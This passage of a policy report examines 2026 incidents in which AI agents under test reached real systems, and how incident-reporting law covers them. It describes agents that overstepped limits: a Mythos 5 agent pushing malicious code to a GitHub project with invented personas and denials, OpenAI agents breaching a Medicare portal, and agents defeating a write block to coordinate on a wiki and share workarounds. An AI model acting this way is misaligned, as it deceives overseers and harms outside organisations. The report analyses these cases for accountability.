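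In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on the code-sharing platform GitHub. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the change. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026), another GitHub user publicly identified the code as malicious. The agent denied wrongdoing and substituted a new version. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no real-world harm, but it admitted that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

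AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, when its security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. It stopped the runs within about an hour, told OpenAI on 3 August and published its report the next day, after notifying GitHub. Nobody seems to have asked the institute for a report. The GitHub user who objected to the code had seen part of the attack, but could not have known that it came from a government test. A law for frontier developers might not apply to AISI, because the institute tests other organisations' models.

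OpenAI says the prompt identified the simulated networks the agents were to attack and named several systems as off limits, but did not explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope. But AISI found the same behaviour in runs where the agent had all the instructions it needed, so the faulty prompt is only part of the explanation.

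The institute said it had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. In its August report, it promised tighter network controls and a specific justification for any internet access. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that the institute later decided to run future evaluations without internet access.

### Operational failure or misaligned models?

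In July, Anthropic judged its incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". "Harness" is another word for scaffolding, and alignment means, roughly, that a model behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic reasoned that the models had wrongly been told they had no internet access and so took real systems for parts of a simulation. It also pointed out that its most recent model had stopped when it realised where it was.

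The same post contained evidence against this view. In all four Opus 4.7 runs, the model eventually recognised that its target was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 noted early that publishing its package would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real. It then dismissed this concern, partly because the system clock showed the year 2026. So in five of the six runs, a model saw signs that it was attacking something real and continued.

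Anthropic revised its judgement in September, conceding that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers had since rerun the models from chosen points in the transcripts with altered evidence. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the preceding context, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

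Anthropic now attributes the attacks partly to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness. Opus 4.7 did better than Mythos 5 in one respect, because it was much less likely to proceed when there were hints that nobody had authorised the attack. In July, Anthropic was optimistic partly because the internal research model had stopped, but that may have been luck, since the model kept attacking in most of the reruns. Google's three cases call for similar caution, because a model that stopped each time might not do so again.

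Further experiments on the GitHub attack support the same conclusion. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports results that AISI and Anthropic published on 23 October. When Anthropic reran the test from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of runs, while three other models did so in 0 to 13%. AISI told Mythos 5 outright that its target was a real person with no part in the test, but the attack rate did not fall, according to Punto Informatico. This is worse than Anthropic's September finding that unambiguous evidence made the model stop, though the two experiments used different incidents.

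The comparison between models is the strongest evidence against a purely operational explanation. If the test setup were the whole problem, models placed in similar conditions should have behaved more alike. Anthropic still believes, surely rightly, that its own incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But the open connection explains only how the agents could reach real companies, not why they continued after noticing that the companies might be real. A reporting form that allowed only one cause would have left out either the test setup or the models' behaviour. On 30 July Anthropic would probably have chosen the test setup, an explanation it later had to qualify.

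Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the answer. The company has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out that METR's November report on Anthropic was about the use of AI in research and was separate from this investigation.

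### Does "escape" describe all three situations?

In July, OpenAI's agents got past a working barrier to reach Hugging Face. In Irregular's tests, the barrier was missing by mistake. At AISI, the operator allowed internet access, but the agents exceeded the scope of their task. OpenAI's 13 May case, which involved an exposed login token, was the same kind as AISI's.

"Escape" is a good word for when an agent defeats a barrier, but when the barrier was missing, it implies an effort to get out that the agent never had to make. An Irregular spokesperson told Reuters that Meta's case did not involve a "sandbox escape". The word is plainly wrong for the AISI case, as the institute said. Its sandbox was meant to keep agents away from its other internal systems, and no agent tried to break through it.

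These denials are accurate, but they also suit the organisations that make them, because "misconfiguration" sounds like a fault that someone has already fixed, while "escape" sounds like a dangerous model. If a law required reports of "sandbox escapes" without defining the term, Irregular's customers and AISI could all plausibly answer that they had none. The term can also overstate what happened. Blunt Rochester wrote of "successful efforts by these models to gain unauthorized internet access", which is true of OpenAI's agents in July but not of Meta's, which found the connection already open.

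How an agent got online also doesn't reliably show how much harm it did. The agents in Irregular's tests faced no barrier to the internet, yet they stole credentials and deleted a real company's records. A company whose database an agent has copied needs the same warning whether or not the agent escaped a sandbox.

A rule could refer to intrusions instead of escapes. That would cover the cases in Irregular's tests but fit AISI's most serious case badly, because the agent was trying to persuade a maintainer to accept malicious code, which required no unauthorised access. AISI's own term, "unsanctioned action", is broad enough for all three situations, but it works only if the operator has made clear what it sanctions. Anthropic's prompts did not specify which systems were in scope. AISI's prompt did, but it omitted what the agents were allowed to do on the internet.

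## Incidents that fit the category poorly: a German wiki, a Medicare portal, visa forms and a police tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder while performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Anthropic's instructions ruled out purchases, logins, new accounts, entering personal data and destructive submissions, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

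The model did not bypass any barrier or break into anything, but the test affected an outside organisation, which heard about it eleven weeks later. Three other cases that came to light in 2026 are also hard to classify. OpenAI agents used a German wiki as a message board, another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health portal, and an Anthropic model applied for US visas.

### The German wiki

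DseWiki is a 25-year-old German-language site for programmers that had received only 20 edits in the past decade. On 24 May, OpenAI's agents began posting there. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, written by the researchers who found the activity, counts about 17,000 edits that appear to come from agents, under more than 3,700 names. Reuters reported more than 15,000. The agents chose their own names, so the number of names may differ from the number of agents.

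The agents had to answer timed questions, usually in five rounds, by looking things up on the web. Many of them got questions that others had already answered, so a shared page of answers was very useful. They began coordinating in large numbers on 16 June and made about 13,000 edits over the next seven days. Besides pooling answers, they shared ways around OpenAI's restrictions. One agent posted a technique, and 14 minutes later another claimed it had worked. When the wiki's administrator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, an agent made a backup with a name starting with "ZZZ" so it would last longer.

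OpenAI had let the agents read the web but blocked them from writing to it, so the agents defeated a working barrier when they posted to the wiki. The escape was narrow, since they could already reach the wiki and gained only the ability to post there. The researchers could not tell whether the task was part of training or an evaluation, though Fortune (2026) describes it as an evaluation.

It is harder to say whether this was an intrusion. A wiki is open to edits from strangers, but the agents also tried to impersonate an administrator and attempted at least one common kind of web attack. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, called the activity a hacking attempt, and OpenAI disputed this, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. The deletions seem to matter more than the label, because it is difficult to argue that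 the agents still had permission to post more once the administrator was removing their pages. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, classes the case as harm to property and disruption of a virtual community. Its AI-generated summary dates the case to 2024, two years too early.

The researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the pages in late August while looking for unauthorised agent activity. OpenAI acknowledged the incident on 5 September, after Reuters reported it. The company had previously said that the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach and would not have belonged in a report on it. That is a reasonable scope for one report, but OpenAI had published no other report that would have covered the wiki.

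OpenAI also said that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment in training, evaluation and deployment (The Business Times, *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki*, 2026). This may explain why the company was unsure what to tell regulators, but it is a weaker excuse for keeping the incident quiet, because OpenAI did not need an industry standard to tell the wiki's administrator who was filling the site with posts.

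The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites. Its report, *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026), describes edits that it attributes to OpenAI's agents, almost all on test pages, and failed attempts to compromise a public note-taking tool. The Foundation found no evidence that the agents had compromised its systems or data. The agents also made millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage of one of its data services in May. A rule that covered only intrusions would not cover the outage, even though cyber-incident rules generally cover the availability of systems as well as access to them.

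### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June Australian time (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and the agent ran without the usual safeguards of a public model. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal, which the agency Services Australia runs.

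OpenAI told the agency that its model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. Cybernews' *OpenAI agent hacks another Australian government system* contradicts this, listing credentials among the things the agent retrieved.

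The Medicare portal case is the clearest intrusion of the four, but it was probably not a sandbox escape. The agent seems to have had web access for its research, so it bypassed Services Australia's security rather than a sandbox's. It is also unclear whether the task was an evaluation. OpenAI called it one in a statement to ABC News, but Cybernews reports that the company described it as a training exercise. The intrusion affected Services Australia the same way in either case, but under a rule limited to evaluations, OpenAI's duty to report could depend on which description was correct.

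OpenAI's agents also visited other Australian government sites. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, described those interactions as "entirely normal", but the Australian broadcaster ABC later reported that hundreds of agents had spent almost a week trying different tactics to get data from the health institute. On 2 October, OpenAI disclosed a second case, in which a model had obtained unpublished fire statistics from a parks service in New South Wales (ABC News, *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*, 2026). OpenAI said the model had queried the service in a way that "went beyond its intended use".

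### Visa applications and a murder tip

The visa applications reached the US State Department through a website open to applicants. An official said that an Anthropic model had submitted 19 in August 2025 and another in May 2026, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). The department processed none of them, and the official said nobody had hacked its systems. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* adds that the applications were incomplete, but dates all of them to 2026. The official's dates are probably more reliable, though the one-year difference greatly changes the length of the delay.

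A report that Anthropic published on 9 October may explain some of the applications. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes one case from the report, in which an unreleased research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form instead. Anthropic did not name the agency, so this may not be the visa case. As in Irregular's test with the shared domain name, the model replaced a simulated target with a real one when the simulation failed.

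The Philadelphia tip had no simulated target. Haiku 4.5 wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. It left the name and contact fields blank. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the model was producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone. The police found no unauthorised access to their systems, and the tip never reached homicide investigators because it was flagged as spam. Officials did not explain why it was flagged, so a more convincing tip might have got through.

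The White House used much stronger language. Its statement, quoted by Ghaffary in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, referred to "the unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems" and came as the administration demanded that companies disclose such incidents. The statement covered all the cases Anthropic had reported that day, and some did involve unauthorised access. In one, Claude Mythos Preview exploited a flaw in a university's server to run commands on it. But "fraudulent" suggests an intention to deceive, which Anthropic says it did not see in the police case. Neither the police nor the State Department described a break-in.

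### What a rule on sandbox escapes would miss

| Case | Setting | Barrier | Intrusion | Who was affected | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki | Training or evaluation | Agents defeated a working block on writing to the web | Disputed | The wiki's administrator and users | Outside researchers, and apparently OpenAI staff before them |
| Medicare portal | Evaluation or training | Web access apparently allowed | Yes | Services Australia | OpenAI |
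| Visa applications | Internal testing | Live site reachable | No, according to the State Department | The State Department | Anthropic |
| Police tip | Internal testing | Web access allowed | No, according to the police | Philadelphia police | Anthropic |

A rule limited to "sandbox escapes in evaluations" would cover at most the wiki incident, and even there OpenAI could dispute both that it was a sandbox escape and that it happened in an evaluation. The worst omission would be the Medicare breach, because it was an intrusion into a government system and the government had failed to notice it.

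Including training in the category would remove one of these problems with few drawbacks. The same agents may do the same kind of task in training or evaluation, and outsiders often can't tell which it was. The category would still leave out ordinary use. Search Engine Journal also describes a case in which Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee while an Anthropic researcher was using it for internal work. Nobody was testing or training the model at the time, but it behaved much like the models under test.

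Replacing "escape" with "intrusion" would bring in the Medicare portal and probably the New South Wales fire data. It would still leave out the visa applications and the police tip, and there is a good case for leaving them out of any cyber category. If a false tip counted as a cyber incident because it damages the integrity of police information, so would every false statement on a web form, and the reports would include many trivial mistakes. For example, in another of Anthropic's evaluations, Haiku 4.5 submitted forms by accident because it expected one more confirmation page.

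The police still had reason to want to know where the tip came from. A false lead in a murder inquiry can waste investigators' time and mislead a family, and the police could not have identified the sender from an anonymous form. A short notice to the police would have been enough, without a full incident report to a regulator.

### How long the delays were

The Philadelphia police complained of a "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip. The delay was actually 81 days and had two causes. The tip went undetected for 72 days, from 18 July to 28 September, and Anthropic then took nine days to tell the police.

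The Medicare delay divides in the same way. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach in Australian time. Counting from 18 June gives 84 days because it mixes the American date of the breach with the Australian date of the email. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, and the email followed 29 days later.

| Case | Event to detection | Detection to telling the victim | Event to public disclosure |
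|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki | 28 days, if OpenAI staff found it on 21 June | Unknown | About 15 weeks |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | 97 days |
| New South Wales fire data | 3 to 4 months | 2 days | 3 to 4 months |
| Visa applications (batch of 19) | About 13 months, if filed in August 2025 | Under three weeks | 13 to 14 months |
| Police tip | 72 days | 9 days | 83 days |

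Where both dates are known, the interval before discovery is the longer one. A deadline that runs from discovery would not shorten it, and might give a company a reason to search less carefully. How long an event stays hidden depends on what the company looks for. According to Anthropic's report, as quoted by PJ Media, the company reviewed transcripts for milder cases only after it had searched for more incidents as severe as its earlier ones. For much of the time that the police tip went undetected, Anthropic was therefore searching for something more serious. A legal category that included lesser incidents might have changed the order of that search, but it would also have made the search larger.

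OpenAI's record suggests that deadlines could shorten the second interval by weeks. The company took at least 29 days to notify Services Australia, but in the New South Wales case it discovered the access on a Tuesday and told officials on the Thursday, after a 48-hour review, as Digital Trends' *OpenAI reveals another Australian government data breach caused by its AI agent* reports. The New South Wales case may have been simpler to investigate, and the prime minister's public criticism of the company a week earlier probably sped up the notification.

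The wiki case shows why a reporting deadline would have to specify whose knowledge counts as detection. Server logs show visits, starting on 21 June, from addresses that the researchers attribute to OpenAI employees. The agents almost stopped posting the next day, though they made a few edits on 1 and 2 July. Yet Reuters reported in September that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident only weeks earlier. Both can be true if some staff knew in June and did not tell the people responsible for disclosure, as happened with the early warnings before the Hugging Face attack. If only senior managers' knowledge counts, other staff could know about an incident for months before the company had to report it.

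### Australia's response

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the Medicare breach in New York on 23 September. In remarks quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), he called the situation "obviously unacceptable" and criticised OpenAI for not notifying the government until 10 September. He also said an investigation would examine why the government's own systems had not detected the breach.

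The delay continued after OpenAI's email. The company reported a "security vulnerability" to an address that Services Australia provides for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They then spent several days confirming that the vulnerability existed, which is a sensible response to a report of a flaw but a slow one if someone has already exploited it. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email, and the public learned of it after two weeks. Information Age reports that government staff worried in the meantime that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

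OpenAI apologised on Tuesday 29 September, the day it reportedly discovered the New South Wales case. It called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident" (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). The company admitted that it should have notified the government sooner and offered to help develop practical ways for developers and governments to identify, disclose and respond to such events. Much of what went wrong after the breach was familiar, even though the cause was new. Services Australia needed to be told promptly and plainly that an intruder had been on its server, in a message addressed to someone with the authority to act.

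The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review by its agencies. On 23 November, at the request of Senator Fatima Payman, the minister for government services tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. The incident also strengthened the government's case for introducing dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027. If that legislation includes a duty to report, a deadline could shorten delays like the 29 days before OpenAI's email. Designating a recipient could also save much of the time the message then spent inside the government. Shortening the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach would require a different measure, such as a duty to monitor agents while they have internet access.

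## General cyber-incident law: who must report an intrusion by an AI system

US law largely treats an intrusion as an incident whether a person or a program carries it out, so it would usually cover an AI agent copying files from somebody else's server. This supports the argument that a new category is unnecessary. The argument is much weaker on who must report, because nearly all existing duties fall on the organisation whose systems the intruder entered. The developer that ran the agent often knows more about the event but usually has no duty to report it.

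### The federal definition of an incident

US federal law defines "incident" broadly enough to cover almost everything that went wrong in the 2026 tests. Under 44 U.S.C. § 3552(b)(2), an event is an incident if, "without lawful authority", it puts the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or systems in actual or imminent danger. An event also qualifies if it violates, or imminently threatens to violate, the law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies.

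The federal definition of an incident doesn't require an attacker, intent or harm. OpenAI's agents had already caused an incident in June when they broke the company's security rules by taking administrator control of its package service, two weeks before they reached Hugging Face's production servers. An agent's use of a connection left open by mistake could also qualify if the operator's policy prohibited it.

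However, the definition belongs to a law on the security of federal agencies and applies to their systems and those that contractors or other organisations run for them. *3004.470-2 Definitions*, from the Department of Homeland Security's contracting rules, repeats both parts of the definition. A US agency that tested AI agents on its own network would have to treat an escape as an incident even if no damage followed, while a private developer running the same test on its own machines would not. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), federal civilian agencies must report cyber incidents, whereas the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) only encourages other organisations to do so.

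### The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act

Congress passed a wider reporting law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), in 2022, after a ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline the year before. It will require organisations in 16 sectors to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred, and to report ransom payments within 24 hours.

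The act defines a cyber incident more narrowly than the definition for federal agencies does. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, which contains the act, excludes an occurrence that "imminently, but not actually," jeopardises a system. CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), the proposed rule to implement the act, also has no equivalent of the agency definition's clause on policy violations. Near misses and failed attempts to gain access therefore fall outside the reporting duty.

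An incident must also be substantial, which under the proposal means that it leads to at least one of these effects:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability
- a serious impact on the safety and resiliency of the organisation's operations
- a disruption of its ability to do business or deliver goods or services
- unauthorised access that came through a compromised supply chain or a compromised cloud, managed service or hosting provider

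For the first three effects, the cause of the incident does not matter. CISA says that the attacker's technique typically does not matter either, partly because a fixed list of techniques would keep the agency from learning about new ones. An intrusion by an AI agent therefore needs no special mention.

The thresholds would still exclude some of the 2026 cases. An intrusion using a guessed password, as in one of the Gemini cases, might not cause a "substantial" loss of confidentiality if the agent stopped immediately. The malicious package that Mythos 5 published on PyPI is more likely to qualify, because unauthorised access through a compromised supply chain counts without a further test of severity. The security company whose scanner ran the package might have had to report the incident, if the act covered the company.

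The rule would cover an organisation in one of the 16 sectors if it exceeds the official limit for a small business in its industry. It would also cover smaller organisations that meet a criterion for their sector, such as knowingly supplying information technology to the federal government. CISA estimated that about 316,000 entities would be subject to the rule, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). OpenAI is far too large to be a small business, so it would almost certainly be covered as an information technology company. Hugging Face probably would be too, but that depends on its size and customers.

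None of this is binding yet. The act gave CISA 18 months from its April 2024 proposal to issue a final rule. CISA missed that deadline and sent the rule to the White House for review about a year later, on 1 October 2026. MeriTalk reports that the review was still under way on 11 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. The final text may be narrower than the proposal. Federal News Network's *CISA revives push toward long-awaited cyber incident reporting rules* (2026) reports critics' complaints that the draft covered too many entities and defined reportable incidents ambiguously.

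### The organisation that "experiences" the incident

CIRCIA requires a covered entity to report a covered incident that it "experiences." Under CISA's proposal, if a cloud company's failure causes a serious incident at a customer, the duty to report falls "solely" on the customer. The cloud company must report only if it is itself a covered entity and the effects on it are serious enough to meet a threshold. The same reading would leave OpenAI with no duty to report what its agents did to Hugging Face, although CISA was not writing about AI developers.

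OpenAI might have had to report the agents' intrusion into its own systems. On 19 July they took over a research cluster and read hundreds of secrets, and CISA says that even brief access to privileged credentials could be a substantial loss of confidentiality. An incident doesn't need an outsider, so the fact that OpenAI launched the agents itself would not rule out a report. CISA says that a case in which an employee gets administrator access through a gap in a company's controls could qualify if the effects were serious enough.

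On this reading, the rule might have applied before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI knew about the takeover of the package service by 5 July. If that counted as a substantial incident, a report would have been due by about 8 July, three days before the agents reached Hugging Face's production servers. That is far from certain, because the service supported research and OpenAI could have called the damage minor. Still, general cyber law could require early reports of some escapes if the agent first does enough damage to its operator's own network. An agent that leaves through an open connection, as in Irregular's tests, may do no damage there.

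### The exclusion for good-faith testing

Congress told CISA to exclude from mandatory reporting incidents that someone causes in good faith in response to a "specific request" from the owner or operator of the information system. One example is a penetration test, in which a company hires specialists to attack its systems. Hugging Face made no such request, so the exclusion shouldn't affect its duty to report.

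However, CISA explains that the request need not come from the organisation that suffers the damage. For example, if a cloud provider authorises a test of its own systems that accidentally cuts off its customers, neither the provider nor the customers would have to report it. A developer could try to argue that it had also authorised a test on its own systems and that the damage elsewhere was an accident. But the comparison fits Hugging Face poorly, because the agents broke into its servers directly, while the cloud provider's customers only lost a service they depended on.

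The exclusion is a more serious problem for reporting the damage inside OpenAI's network. OpenAI owned the network and had requested the test, and CISA's examples of excluded events include an authorised penetration test that accidentally causes a real incident. The best argument against applying the exclusion is that OpenAI asked its agents to exploit specified flaws in target programs, not to attack its research cluster. That argument seems right, given the word "specific" in the exclusion, but a company that would rather not report could reasonably disagree. CISA could remove the doubt by stating in the final rule that the exclusion stops applying when the tester goes beyond the request.

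### What a victim can report about an unknown attacker

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know whose agent had attacked it. That would not have prevented it from reporting under CIRCIA or excused it from doing so. Under the U.S. Code, a report must identify those believed responsible only "where applicable", and must include only the required information that is available. CISA adds that the victim need not be certain of the cause, as long as it reasonably believes that somebody acted without lawful authority.

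Hugging Face could therefore have given CISA the dates, the affected systems, the techniques the agents used and the kinds of data they reached. After OpenAI called on 20 July, Hugging Face would have had to send the new information promptly in a supplemental report, but it could pass on only what OpenAI chose to tell it. OpenAI held the transcripts and the information about the agents' instructions, the safeguards it had turned down for the test and the alert of 27 June. The act also requires covered entities to preserve data relevant to the incidents they must report, which would have protected Hugging Face's server logs but not necessarily OpenAI's transcripts of the attack.

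On 9 November CISA introduced a more detailed form for the reports it already accepts. According to MeriTalk, the form asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or insider threats, and it uses MITRE's catalogue to describe "adversary activity". CISA wants to recognise related attacks that would otherwise look separate, as the incidents at Hugging Face and OpenAI did at first. A developer reporting its own test agent would have more trouble with the form, since the agent is not exactly an adversary or an insider, although a written description could explain what the categories miss.

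### Investors, personal data and criminal law

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires publicly traded companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors, as CNA explained in September 2026. An incident can therefore stay private for more than four days while the company assesses it. The rule covers incidents that endanger the company's own systems or the information in them. Google's parent company and Meta are both publicly traded, but the rule does not clearly cover a break-in by one of their models at another company. Even if it did, a brief intrusion into a few outside companies would probably not be material to businesses of that size.

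Breach-notification laws protect individuals rather than investors. CNA notes that all 50 states require companies to notify people, and in some cases regulators, when a breach exposes certain types of personal information. State laws generally put this duty on the business that owns the data, and require a company that only stores the data to tell the owner. The US has no comprehensive federal equivalent, though federal laws cover some companies in fields such as health care and finance. Fischer and Presta observe that most of the reported attacks by agents did not expose personal data, in which case these laws would not require anyone to report them.

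Breach laws also fail when the victim does not know about the breach, because it then cannot notify its customers. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered were unaware of the intrusion. The developer's transcripts may show exactly whose records the agent took, but these laws do not clearly require the developer to pass that information on.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, does not require anyone to report an intrusion, so the authorities may not learn of one even if it is a crime. Fischer and Presta point out that the law requires proof of intentional access without authorisation, or in excess of it, and they argue that no clearly responsible party can be identified when an AI system acts by itself. The second point is too strong, because OpenAI and Anthropic both identified themselves as the operators of the agents. Intent is harder to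 establish, since nothing published about the July attack suggests that anyone at the company intended the agent to enter the victim's systems.

CNA suggests that prosecutors could argue that a company recklessly or knowingly allowed the misconduct. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, however, recklessness is enough only for the damage that follows an intentional access, so prosecutors would still have to prove intent to gain access. The argument may be more plausible if a company keeps running the same test after learning that its agents break into real systems. Prosecuting a company for a single unexpected escape looks difficult, but the prospect of prosecution could still make its lawyers less willing to volunteer details.

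The reporting rules do not require proof of intent. CIRCIA's test is whether an incident jeopardised a system "without lawful authority", which can be true even if nobody intended it. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could also act without proving a crime. According to CNA, it could pursue a company that concealed known dangers or made inaccurate claims about its safeguards. This power might deter misleading accounts of an intrusion, but it sets no deadline for reporting one.

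### The European rules

The EU's NIS2 Directive similarly requires certain organisations in important sectors to report significant incidents affecting their services, with an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. In the early warning, the organisation must state, where applicable, whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act, but it does not have to name a culprit. Organisations may also report near misses voluntarily.

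Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the organisation that controls personal data must notify the data protection authority of a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A company that processes the data for that organisation must inform it of the breach. If an agent copies personal data, its developer may have its own obligations for the copy, but the organisation that lost control of the data must still report the original breach.

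The Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, applies to manufacturers of software and other digital products. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products, with a first warning due within 24 hours. In a case like July's, JFrog could have to report, because OpenAI's agents escaped by exploiting its software. But the act defines active exploitation as exploitation by a "malicious actor" without the system owner's permission, and it is uncertain whether an agent in its operator's own test counts as a malicious actor. Any report would concern the software flaw and could omit the agents' other actions.

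Applied to the July intrusion, the rules would have required the following.

| Rule | Hugging Face, whose systems the agents entered | OpenAI, whose agents entered them |
|---|---|---|
| Federal definition of an incident | No duty, unless it ran the systems for a federal agency | No duty, unless it ran the systems for a federal agency |
| CIRCIA, had the proposed rule been in force | Report within 72 hours, if covered | Possibly report the compromise of its own network |
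| SEC rule | None, because its shares were not publicly traded | None, because its shares were not publicly traded |
| State breach laws | Notify individuals or data owners if the stolen data included protected personal information | No clear duty |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | No duty to report, though it went to law enforcement | No duty to report |
| NIS2 | Report, if covered and if the effects were significant | Probably none, because its products were unaffected |
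| GDPR | Notify the authority or the data's controller if personal data was involved | No clear duty for Hugging Face's data |
| Cyber Resilience Act | None in July, before the duty began | None in July, before the duty began |

### Are the existing categories enough?

The best argument for relying on general cyber law is that a rule based on damage works from the first day, without anyone having to know what the intruder was. Hugging Face guessed wrongly about the kind of model that had attacked it, and another victim might not recognise an agent at all. If a special duty for victims applied only to intrusions by AI agents under test, victims could not know whether they had to report until the developer came forward.

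A single channel would also have practical advantages. Companies would have one familiar deadline to plan for, and the act requires CISA to pass reports to the appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours. The act also exempts reports from freedom-of-information requests and restricts how state and local governments can use their contents for regulation. These protections partly address the Frontier Model Forum's worry that companies share less when they fear the consequences.

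Each additional reporting duty takes time from people who are trying to stop an attack. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, told an audience in June that Congress had wanted CIRCIA "to be the one, not just one another one". National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross says in Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) that "a lot of attention" has gone into fitting the final rule into existing requirements.

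So far, though, the single channel is mostly an aspiration. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that the SEC's rule and a separate 72-hour duty for defence contractors will continue alongside CIRCIA. A company can satisfy CIRCIA by reporting to another federal agency only if that agency has an agreement with CISA, and in June Federal News Network found few details about progress on those agreements. Hugging Face could have had to report one intrusion to CISA, several states and European authorities. A poorly designed AI category would add to this existing duplication.

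The more serious objection is that victims may not have the information a report needs. In the Medicare breach and at least two of Anthropic's cases, the victim did not know about the intrusion until the developer told it. A reporting duty that begins when the victim learns of an intrusion would have produced no report before then. It also would not help victims too small to be covered, such as the administrator of the German wiki. A victim that does report can describe the break-in, but not why the agent was running, what it had been told to do, or whether its sandbox had a working barrier.

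Addressing these failures requires a reporting duty for the organisation that ran the agent, not a new definition of an intrusion. Reports could go through CISA's existing channel and follow its existing deadlines. CISA probably cannot create this duty through the final rule, because Congress assigned the duty to report to the entity that "experiences" an incident. The act already lets developers report voluntarily, but disclosure then depends on their willingness to do so.

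## "Critical safety incidents" under the laws of California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have passed laws that require AI developers to report incidents involving their own models. These laws avoid the main weakness of general cyber law, which puts nearly all reporting duties on the victim. But they define the reportable event, a "critical safety incident", so narrowly that California officials said the July attack on Hugging Face did not qualify.

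Only California's law, SB 53, was in force at the time. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both start on 1 January 2027. New York's governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, the law firm Wiley reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Hugging Face disclosed the breach ten days later, so all three states had settled on their definitions before the attack became public.

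### One definition in three laws

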